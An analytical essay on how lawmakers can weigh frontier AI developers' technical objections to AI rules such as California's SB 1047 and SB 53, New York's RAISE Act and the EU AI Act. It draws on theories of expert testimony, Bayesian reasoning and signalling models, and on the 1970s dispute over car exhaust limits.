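# Weighing AI developers' technical objections to proposed AI rules

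## What developers know and how they object to a rule

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train some of the most capable AI models. When a legislature proposes rules for them, they answer with letters, testimony and consultation responses. Much of this is ordinary lobbying, but some of it is technical objections, which are claims that a rule cannot work, or will misfire, because of how companies build, test or release models. Lawmakers find these hard to handle because the company usually knows more than they do about the facts in question and gains if they weaken the rule.

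The weight an objection deserves depends partly on whether it rests on something the company knows and outsiders don't. To judge that, a reader needs a rough idea of how developers build a model.

### How developers make a frontier model

A model consists largely of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages by which developers arrive at these numbers, which nobody writes by hand.

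Developers start by gathering text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some harmful content. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of these examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Laws measure the size of the effort by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). If 100,000 chips each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach 10^26, the threshold in the American laws described below, after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An outsider can estimate such a figure from the size of a data centre, but the developer has it in its own logs, along with the full list of what went into the training data.

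Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave well with users. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how the model behaves. Developers may train it on worked examples from one field, or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that software can confirm are correct. They typically alternate between fine-tuning and testing until they are satisfied with the results. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders see the published score, but the developer also sees the intermediate versions, the safeguards that failed and the test runs it left out.

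If the company then releases the model through a service, the weights stay on its servers, and it can monitor use, add filters or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights (an "open-weight" release), anyone can copy, run and alter the model, and the company can't see most of that use or withdraw the copies. A company may also use a model internally before any release, possibly without anyone outside the company knowing that it exists.

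*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because both the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use the models and to what effect. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model trained on the test questions will score too high.

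Scores varied widely between companies, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. AI21 Labs published its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure mostly depends on how much priority a company gives it. Much of what lawmakers don't know about models is therefore information that companies have chosen to withhold, and a developer who complains that lawmakers misunderstand the technology could often help by disclosing more.

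### The rules in dispute

California's SB 1047 is the oldest of the American bills discussed here. Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and the state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, as Local News Matters reported. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for testing the model and limiting catastrophic risk. In August a committee accepted several changes that companies had requested, including one that narrowed the state's power to sue before a catastrophe occurred. The legislature passed the amended bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

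After the veto, Wiener introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It has been in force since January 2026. Anthropic (2025), which endorsed the bill, wrote that its main provisions require large developers to publish a safety framework, release a transparency report before deploying a powerful new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The companies decide what goes into their frameworks and are then accountable for following them. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), Wiener presented the bill as a second attempt by a different method.

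New York followed with the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education). The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that it would be amended. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said the amendments largely aligned the act with California's law. According to another firm, Davis Polk, Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The compute threshold is again 10^26 operations, and the developer's later fine-tuning counts towards it, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The heavier duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's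 *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began to apply a year later. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, have extra duties because the Act presumes that such models carry systemic risk. The GPAI code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

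### Six kinds of claim

An objection letter mixes very different kinds of statements, often in the same paragraph. The letters on SB 1047 include all six kinds.

A report of experience describes what happened when a company did something. An infeasibility claim is that nobody can meet a requirement. A cost claim is that compliance is possible but would take a certain amount of money, time or staff. These claims draw mainly on inside knowledge. In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) called it impractical to specify every pre-release test in reproducible detail before starting a training run that lasts months. Someone who has planned such a run is well placed to judge this. In the same letter, Anthropic made a cost claim that favours regulation, reporting that it had found its own safety policy a reasonable burden for a company able to train a model of that size.

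However, an objection labeled technical does not necessarily rest on a developer's inside knowledge. Meta objected that no benchmarks existed for the testing SB 1047 required, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. That objection supports a claim of infeasibility, but academic researchers could confirm or dispute it because the field is partly public.

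Some objections are forecasts of what will follow if the rule passes. Google predicted that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Google knows its own plans but has no special knowledge of what rivals, investors and engineers will do, and an economist might predict that better. A company's forecast about its own conduct is harder to weigh, because the company knows its intentions but can also make the forecast come true.

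Anyone with some legal training can read a bill and check what it says. More than 130 start-up founders signed a letter saying that SB 1047 could send developers "to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Local News Matters traced the claim to a clause that made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing. Companies can still help by spotting problems in a bill's wording. Anthropic noticed wording that might have barred outside testers from a model until someone had tested it. A legislator could then check that wording without trusting the company.

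Policy preferences are views about who should regulate, how strictly, and how much risk is tolerable. Developers are entitled to these views, but knowing how to train a model doesn't give their views extra authority.

### OpenAI's letter of 21 August 2024

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047 ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the nineteen-paragraph letter.

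| Paragraphs | What Kwon wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Introduces OpenAI, backs federal regulation, supports the intent behind some provisions of the bill | Policy preference |
| 4 | Frontier models need federal rules, which will foster innovation better than a "patchwork of state laws" | Policy preference, forecast |
| 5 | The bill addresses weapons risks through SSPs and gives enforcement and compliance roles to the attorney general and a Board of Frontier Models | Reading of the legal text |
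| 6 | Federal agencies have the expertise, and states that compete for the same staff will dilute it | Policy preference, forecast |
| 7 | Lists international declarations, White House commitments and an executive order | Public record, in support of a preference |
| 8 | A federal framework would help against China, and federal authorities can best weigh open against closed models | Forecast, policy preference |
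| 9 | Shares concerns about California's technological lead | Forecast |
| 10–11 | Cites members of Congress who fear that companies will incorporate elsewhere or withhold models, and that innovation will suffer | Forecast, borrowed |
| 12 | The bill would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave the state | Forecast |
| 13 | Supports the bill's goal and welcomes federal progress | Policy preference |
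| 14 | Federal commitments reinforced OpenAI's existing practices | Report of experience |
| 15–16 | Endorses three bills in Congress and praises the federal approach | Policy preference |
| 17–19 | States should keep to matters such as hiring bias, deepfakes and infrastructure; Washington should regulate AI as it does telephones and the internet | Policy preference |

In the letter, Kwon does not claim that compliance is infeasible or discuss what it would cost OpenAI. Only paragraph 14 mentions the company's own practices, and he does not say which practices he means or how they compare with an SSP.

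The remaining objections concern jurisdiction, competitiveness and talent. The jurisdiction argument is partly sensible, because federal agencies do hold most of the government's expertise on weapons. But it depends on Congress acting, and more than two years later Congress has not passed such a law. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill for developers above 10^26 operations, has been pending since July 2026. One of its two sponsors now wants it to leave stricter state laws in force, according to the same outlet's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

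Kwon offers no figures on competitiveness or talent. He relies on a letter from Representative Zoe Lofgren, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had recently decided not to release advanced multimodal systems in Europe. That is some evidence that companies withhold products from places whose rules they dislike, but little evidence that engineers would relocate. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, nobody can check the forecast directly.

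Senator Scott Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" (*Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). Taken literally, this overstates the case. Kwon criticized the enforcement provisions: he named the SSPs, the attorney general's role and the Board of Frontier Models, and objected to a state running them. But he raised no complaint about the duties themselves, such as testing a model before release or being able to shut it down, so Wiener was right about the part of the bill where a developer's expertise would have counted most.

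Wiener then went further than the letter allows, saying that OpenAI "appears to acknowledge" that those core duties are "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had written only that the company supported the intent behind some provisions, and that he was outlining some of its concerns. OpenAI had also been talking to Wiener's staff for months and may have made technical points there. The lack of technical objections in the letter is still modest evidence that OpenAI had no strong ones to those duties, but it is not an admission that the duties are workable. A company with a strong technical case against a bill has good reason to make it in a letter that it also emails to the press, as OpenAI did, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. A day later, Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener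 as saying that OpenAI "acknowledges" the point, without the "appears to".

Wiener said the claim that companies would leave California was a tired argument. The technology industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law, he said, and no exodus followed. He added that SB 1047 would bind any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. This is a good answer to the fear of relocation, but it does not address Lofgren's other worry, that companies might not release models in the state.

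### A report of experience, and who signs

Anthropic's July letter, unlike OpenAI's, describes a particular event that only people inside the company could have observed. Anthropic's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan much like an SSP, but the company wrote that "applying it to our first product launch uncovered many ambiguities". That event presumably left documents that a legislator could ask to see.

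The sentence would be more useful if Anthropic had named even one of the ambiguities, because a reader cannot tell whether they were trivial or serious. It also doesn't fully support what Anthropic concluded from it. The need to revise a first written plan once it is in use is a good reason to let developers revise their plans. But Anthropic went on to argue that the state should not enforce standards for the plans' content before harm occurs. This is a policy preference, and someone could fully accept Anthropic's account of its experience and still prefer a regulator that updates its standards every year.

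The people who sign such letters seldom ran the tests themselves. Kwon was a strategy officer. Hank Dempsey, who signed for Anthropic, was its state and local policy lead, and Rob Sherman, who signed for Meta, was a deputy chief privacy officer. They may have consulted engineers closely, but legislators still get the information second-hand at best, selected by someone whose job is to influence the bill.

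Technical staff do not always share their company's position. Employees of Meta, OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting SB 1047, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, also backed the bill. He told CalMatters, whose article Local News Matters republished, that in 2022 Microsoft had deployed an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, in breach of internal safety rules. He believed SB 1047 would have prevented the breach or led an employee to report it promptly.

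## How much weight an interested expert's word deserves

A legislator who reads an objection letter usually can't repeat the tests behind it, so she has to judge the people making the claim as well as the claim itself. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can justifiably believe one expert over another and lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

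### Goldman's criteria in a regulator's hands

An expert's arguments are of limited help to a layperson deciding whom to trust, because most of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell whether they are true. She can still notice when one side keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no rebuttal in return, which Goldman treats as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He warns against relying on quickness and polish, because a well-coached witness has those too. Since policy staff write most objection letters, a regulator should ignore polish and put each side's specific points to the other in writing.

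Credentials also have limited use. They show that an engineer knows the field, but the disputed facts often concern one company's systems, which no university or professional body has examined.

An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues, who studied economic analyses of new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that the companies' analyses were wrong, since companies may choose to sponsor work on their most promising drugs. But a reader who saw only company-sponsored analyses would get a much more favourable impression of the drugs. Goldman adds that interests can distort an expert's opinion even when the expert isn't lying, and that a whole field can share a bias, which makes agreement within it hard to interpret.

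Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whether to trust an expert. A layperson can't judge a prediction of an eclipse in 2130 today, but anyone outside on the day can check it. Similarly, only specialists can judge an infeasibility claim before a rule takes effect, but afterwards outsiders can see whether companies comply. Carmakers have a long record on exhaust limits, while frontier developers have a short one because the laws aimed at them are new.

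Some philosophers are more pessimistic than Goldman, and *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up on the problem he posed. But a regulator is better placed than Goldman's novice, who is assumed to lack the time or means to learn more. The regulator can hire specialists, demand documents and question both sides. For now, her most useful evidence is what the companies stand to gain or lose and whether outside experts agree with them, provided those experts reached their views independently.

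### A worked example

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that nobody can meet a proposed requirement. She assumes that companies always object to a rule they can't meet. What she needs to estimate is *q*, the probability that they would also object to a rule they can meet. By Bayes' rule, which tells her how to revise a probability in light of new evidence, the probability that the rule is infeasible once they have objected is:

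0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × *q*)

If companies would object to 90% of feasible rules, their objection raises her estimate that the rule is infeasible only from 0.30 to 0.32. If they would object to just 20%, it raises her estimate to 0.68. The companies know equally much in both cases, but the objection is weaker evidence in the first because they would probably have objected even if the rule were feasible.

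Now she consults an independent expert, who agrees with the companies. This expert is eight times as likely to agree if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds of infeasibility were 0.30 to 0.63, or 0.48. Multiplying by eight gives odds of 3.8, or a probability of 0.79.

| What the legislator has heard | Companies object to 90% of feasible rules | Companies object to 20% of feasible rules |
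|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The companies' objection | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| The objection, and an independent expert who agrees | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| The objection, and an expert who merely repeats it | 0.32 | 0.68 |

In the 90% case, the expert accounts for nearly all of the change in the legislator's estimate. If the legislator had heard only from her, the estimate would have risen from 0.30 to 0.77.

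The last row applies a point that Goldman proves. When two experts, X and Y, agree on a claim, the strength of the evidence is the product of two ratios. The first is how many times more likely X is to believe the claim if it is true than if it is false. The second is the same ratio for Y, given that X believes the claim. If Y is equally likely to follow X whether the claim is true or false, her ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence, even if she sometimes disagrees with X. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

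Ten companies that sign a trade association's draft letter supply roughly one opinion, while an engineer who ran her own test adds a second, even if she works in the same industry. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies Goldman's general principle that agreement without independence adds nothing. Coady's view has some merit in practice. A consultant who can't repeat a developer's experiment may still know which engineers are careful, so her decision to trust one of them gives the legislator some evidence about that engineer's reliability.

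Silence can be more informative than an objection. Suppose companies object to 95% of infeasible rules and 90% of feasible ones. If they say nothing, the legislator's estimate of the probability that the rule is infeasible should fall from 0.30 to 0.18, a much larger change than an objection would have produced. OpenAI's silence about the core duties in SB 1047 is modest evidence that those duties were feasible.

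Nobody has measured *q* for frontier developers, and it will differ between companies. A company that opposes every bill has a high *q*, so its objections deserve less weight than those of a company that accepts most of a bill and objects to two clauses.

### Talk, proof and silence

In the example, an objection is a simple yes or no. Economists have also studied how much detail an interested party can convey, which depends mainly on whether the listener can verify what the party says.

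Crawford and Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), studied talk that costs nothing and that the listener can't check. In terms of AI rules, let the true difficulty of a requirement lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to relax the rule by exactly that amount, and the developer wants it relaxed by a further amount *b*, the bias. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred outcome. The developer knows the difficulty and sends a message. The largest number of distinguishable messages it can credibly send is:

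*N* = −½ + ½√(1 + 2/*b*), rounded up to a whole number

With a bias of 0.05, the expression is 2.7 before rounding, so there are three messages, in effect "easy", "moderate" and "hard". With a bias of 0.25, it is exactly 1, so the developer sends the same message in every case. That message conveys no information, so the regulator does as well by ignoring it.

The three messages differ in precision. At a bias of 0.05, "easy" covers difficulties from 0 to 0.13, "moderate" from 0.13 to 0.47 and "hard" from 0.47 to 1. A developer that calls a rule easy is arguing against its own interest, so the regulator can take it almost literally. If the developer calls the rule hard, the regulator learns only that the difficulty is roughly in the upper half of the range.

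These numbers depend on assuming that the regulator knows the size of the bias, hears from one developer and deals with it once. A developer that expects to return next year has a reputation to protect, so it may be able to convey more. The general result, that the developer's statements become less precise as its interests diverge from the regulator's, holds under broader conditions than the formula does.

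Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that when a speaker can prove its claims, a listener should treat silence as bad news for the speaker's case. Suppose that compliance costs a developer between $1 million and $10 million, in whole millions, and that it can prove the figure by showing its accounts. It wants the regulator to believe the cost is high. A developer with a cost of $10 million will show its accounts. The regulator can then infer that any silent developer has a cost of $9 million or less, so one with a cost of $9 million will want to show its accounts too. The same reasoning applies at each lower cost, until only a developer with a cost of $1 million has nothing to gain by showing its accounts.

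The argument holds only if the regulator knows that the developer has the figures, disclosure does little harm, and lies are detectable. These conditions sometimes fail for AI companies. Publishing the details of a failed safeguard could help attackers, and a company may never have estimated what a rule would cost it. But Anthropic could presumably have described an ambiguity in its safety policy at little risk. A legislator may reasonably suspect that an unspecified problem is smaller than it sounds, but should ask for details before concluding that it is.

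Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), found that competition between interested parties can protect a less sophisticated listener if, for every mistake she might make, some party would gain by correcting it and has the proof to do so. She doesn't have to work out what one party is withholding, because an opponent will disclose it. The protection fails when every party that knows a relevant fact wants to withhold it.

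In AI policy, the people who most want to contradict developers are often advocacy groups without access to the facts. Rival developers have comparable facts, but they may all prefer that lawmakers not learn how cheaply a company can run a test or how often safeguards fail. No company in Wan and colleagues' index, for example, adequately disclosed the overlap between training data and tests. Companies' interests diverge on other questions. A company that keeps its weights private has little reason to protect rivals that publish theirs, so its account of the risks of open weights may include facts that those rivals would leave out, though that company has its own interests too.

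### What studies of AI lobbying have found

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence that leads to policy against the public interest. They held 17 interviews, including one with a group. They contacted nobody who worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models.

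| Channel of industry influence | Interviews that identified it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting (shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider) | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Information management (withholding or selecting facts) | 9 |
| Status, including technical prestige | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These counts reflect opinions in a small sample, which the researchers recruited partly through people they knew. They show what informed observers worried about, but not how often companies succeed. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American policy, but *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

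A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else and can produce more statistics. The same staffer recalled a hearing at which former officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful expertise with points that suited their employer. Another interviewee thought the appearance of industry consensus was the most powerful channel of influence, which is troubling given Goldman's point about experts who echo each other.

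*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Only individuals cited less than businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

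This finding counts against the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical literature. Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference. Just 38 organisations of several types accounted for 55% of self-citations. Among businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

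However, a citation count misses the evidence developers are best placed to give, because a company describing what went wrong in its own training run has no article to cite. The business category also includes every kind of firm that commented, and the study did not examine whether the cited sources supported the claims. Still, the result shows that business comments give a regulator fewer leads to follow up. If she wants to use a company's experience, she'll often have to ask for the records behind it.

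### Two objections to discounting

The discount limits how far the companies' word alone should move the legislator. It would commit the fallacy of attacking the speaker instead of the argument if it concluded that a rule is feasible because the companies that call it infeasible would profit from its defeat. In the worked example, though, their objection slightly raises the probability that the rule is infeasible, even when companies would object to 90% of feasible rules.

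Facts about a speaker are relevant whenever a listener has to take the speaker's word. Goldman imagines someone who sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while a stranger names the colours of passing cars. If he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded, he loses his reason to believe the descriptions. Nobody would call his doubt an unfair attack on the stranger. A financial interest is weaker grounds for doubt than a blindfold, but it is relevant for the same reason.

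The complaint is right about arguments that listeners can check for themselves, such as Anthropic's point about SB 1047's wording on outside testers. The company's motives didn't change the clause's wording, but they did affect which clauses it chose to mention, so a legislator would still have been wise to ask someone else what Anthropic had left out.

A more serious worry is that regulators who discount companies' testimony lose their only informed source. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the large technology companies, which "are not disinterested". Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, because companies bring technical expertise.

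A legislator should still take a discounted claim into account. At 0.32, there is almost a one-in-three chance that nobody can meet the requirement. Suppose that passing an infeasible rule would do twice as much harm as dropping a feasible one. She should then drop the rule if the probability that it is infeasible exceeds one in three, and 0.32 is just short of that. With the decision so close, an independent check is worth paying for. The company's bare word deserves little weight, which is a reason to investigate the objection rather than ignore it.

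A company is also seldom the only informed source. Its engineers, former employees, rivals, customers and outside testers each know some of the facts and have different interests. For some facts, such as the results of unpublished tests, the company does hold all the evidence. The best course then is for the regulator to ask for the records themselves, so that it doesn't have to rely on the company's word alone.

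### Interests on the side of regulation

People who support a rule can have interests too. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, takes its title from laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds and made the public case that politicians needed. Bootleggers profited because the laws shut their legal competitors for the day.

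A frontier developer can stand to lose from a rule, gain from it, or both. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. The same incentive could apply to Anthropic's report that it had found its own safety policy a reasonable burden. Anthropic had already paid for its policy, and a similar legal duty would have imposed costs on rivals that had no such policy. So the report may not have been against Anthropic's interest, even though it weakens a common argument against regulation.

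It is unclear how much to discount companies' support for AI rules. Only three of the interviews dealt with companies using such rules to affect competition. In one, an economist doubted that compliance costs could keep competitors out of an industry with billion-dollar training runs. Most interviewees were more afraid that companies would get weak rules or none. Some companies backed regulation in public but were much less supportive in private, according to press reports that Wei and colleagues cite. A legislator who sees a public endorsement should therefore ask which provisions the company is privately trying to change.

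Supporters of a rule other than AI companies can also have something to gain. A firm that sells audits benefits from a law that requires them. Researchers who study a danger may receive more funding if lawmakers take it seriously, and Goldman notes that practitioners in a field may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders for this reason. Advocates can also be attached to a cause even when they have no money at stake. The questions about *q* apply to all of these groups, including how often each would have called for the rule if the danger were small.

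### A claim beyond the speaker's competence

Sometimes the problem is that the speaker doesn't know. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. Like other parts of the technology industry, it opposed heavy regulation. In fragments of the submission, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, the firm warned that overbearing rules could hand leadership in AI to China.

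Safety advocates often call models "black boxes" because researchers can read every number inside one without being able to explain why it gives a particular answer. In its submission, the firm also told the Lords that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and concluded that the integrity of open-source models was assured. If true, the claim would have removed one of the main arguments for caution about such models.

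The claim was false, and leading researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, rejected it. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation", according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* on the If Anyone Builds It website. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that people still don't understand how neural networks work. The website accompanies a book that warns of catastrophe from AI, so it isn't a neutral source, but the researchers' view is easy to confirm elsewhere. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) sets out unsolved problems in the field, and its contributors came from institutions including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities.

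Interpretability researchers have some interest in calling their problem unsolved, because they work on it, but the retractions are harder to explain by self-interest. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, had made the same claim at a Senate forum and later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. The firm had also put the claim in a letter to President Biden, which the programmer John Carmack signed along with Yann LeCun, then Meta's best-known AI scientist, and others. Carmack later called the statement "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. He was what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector on this claim, because without checking it he would have signed whether or not it was true.

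An investor in AI companies may know a good deal about how regulation affects start-ups, but it has no special access to the state of a research field. The claim did not depend on any company's secrets, so a committee clerk could have tested it by writing to three interpretability researchers. The committee's February 2024 report did warn more generally of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

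The exaggeration had real progress behind it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how researchers began to study systematically what many had long considered inscrutable. But he also wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". His company sells those creations, so this admission goes partly against his interest, although Anthropic also promotes its own interpretability research. Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth* accepts his statement as accurate about the connections between a model's artificial neurons, but objects to treating everything a model does as a mystery. In the article's example, a model acts unethically in one setting and with integrity in another because it responds to text by generating similar text, and researchers understand that part. A developer could therefore also mislead a regulator by claiming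 to understand too little, for instance by blaming the model's opacity for behaviour that the developer's own choice of training text or instructions would explain.

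## Two earlier disputes: car exhaust limits and the export rule on hacking software

Goldman's test of an expert's track record is easier to apply to older industries than to frontier developers. In the two disputes below, companies told an American agency that a rule could not work. Later events largely refuted the carmakers in the first dispute but largely supported the technology companies in the second.

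### The exhaust limits for 1975

In December 1970 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that new cars, starting with the 1975 model year, emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the new limits at 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Congress knew that carmakers couldn't yet meet such limits and wanted to force them to develop the technology.

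It had some reason to distrust the carmakers. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls, and they had settled, according to the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court ruling at the centre of this dispute.

Congress also gave the companies an escape hatch. The head of the EPA could suspend the limits for one year if he found that:

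- a suspension was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare;
- the companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the company applying had established that effective technology was not available in time;
- a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences, along with other information, had not indicated that it was available.

Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors (GM) soon followed. The EPA collected results from 500 test cars, including 116 run by suppliers of emission controls. Many had catalytic converters, which help burn off pollutants in the exhaust before it leaves the car. Only one car, a Chrysler, met both limits, and none had run for the 50,000 miles over which the law required compliance. The Academy had reported in January that the technology was "not available at this time". But it thought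 the larger companies might succeed if, among other conditions, they could replace the converter during the car's life and drivers could buy fuel with very little lead.

William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused the suspension in May. Since no car had completed the distance, his staff had predicted the result with a formula:

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

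For Ford, the staff used factors of about 0.8, which implied that a car's exhaust would get cleaner with age. The Academy had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, its predicted emissions at 50,000 miles would be 0.24 grams with the EPA's factor, and it would pass. With the Academy's factor, they would be 0.75 grams, and it would fail. GM had done little testing of the most promising kind of converter, so the staff calculated how much pollution a converter tested mainly on Fords would have removed from the exhaust of GM cars without converters.

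### Who had to prove that the technology existed

The carmakers appealed, and in February 1973 the court sent the decision back to Ruckelshaus. The court rejected GM's argument that "available" technology had to exist on the day of the application, because engineers could keep improving their designs for much of the two years before production. It was also inclined to agree with the EPA that carmakers could comply by selling fewer models, as long as they met the basic demand for cars.

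The D.C. Circuit divided the burden of proof according to what each side knew. The companies had the test data, so they had to produce it. They did, and the tests showed cars failing. The EPA wanted to override those results with a prediction based on its own method, so it had to show that the method was reliable. The judges found too many unexplained assumptions in it, including the improbable deterioration factors and the hypothetical GM car, but they did not find that the companies' own assumptions were right.

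This division would suit many disputes over AI rules. A developer that calls a test infeasible should produce the records of its attempts, and a regulator who expects the developer to be able to run the test by the deadline should explain why.

The court also compared the harm each possible mistake would do, as the legislator did in the worked example above. If Ruckelshaus wrongly granted the suspension, the country would have dirtier air for a year, but the Academy expected the effect on total emissions to be small because 1974 cars were already much cleaner than older ones. If he wrongly refused it, he would have the legal power to shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs, but the judges thought he would relax the limits at the last minute instead. That would hurt whichever company had spent the most on complying, since its cars would cost more and drive worse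 than its rivals'. So the judges wanted strong evidence before he refused.

Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but doubted that judges should assess deterioration factors at all. He would have required the EPA to let opponents challenge its method and cross-examine witnesses before it decided. His doubts were reasonable, because the majority believed that Ford had a technological lead over GM, but within two months the EPA's new estimates put GM well ahead.

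### What the carmakers got wrong

Ruckelshaus held more than two weeks of new hearings in March 1973. His ruling of 11 April, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), records how far the technology had advanced in a year. Of the six cars in GM's latest test fleet that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits at the end and two almost did.

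The EPA's staff had also revised their method after criticism from the companies. They now estimated, with 95% confidence, that at least 93% of GM's sales could pass the government's tests on pre-production cars. The corresponding minimum was 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, 0% for Chrysler, and 66% for the whole industry. In a new report in February, the Academy also concluded that cars with catalysts would pass, but it doubted that they would stay within the limits in everyday use.

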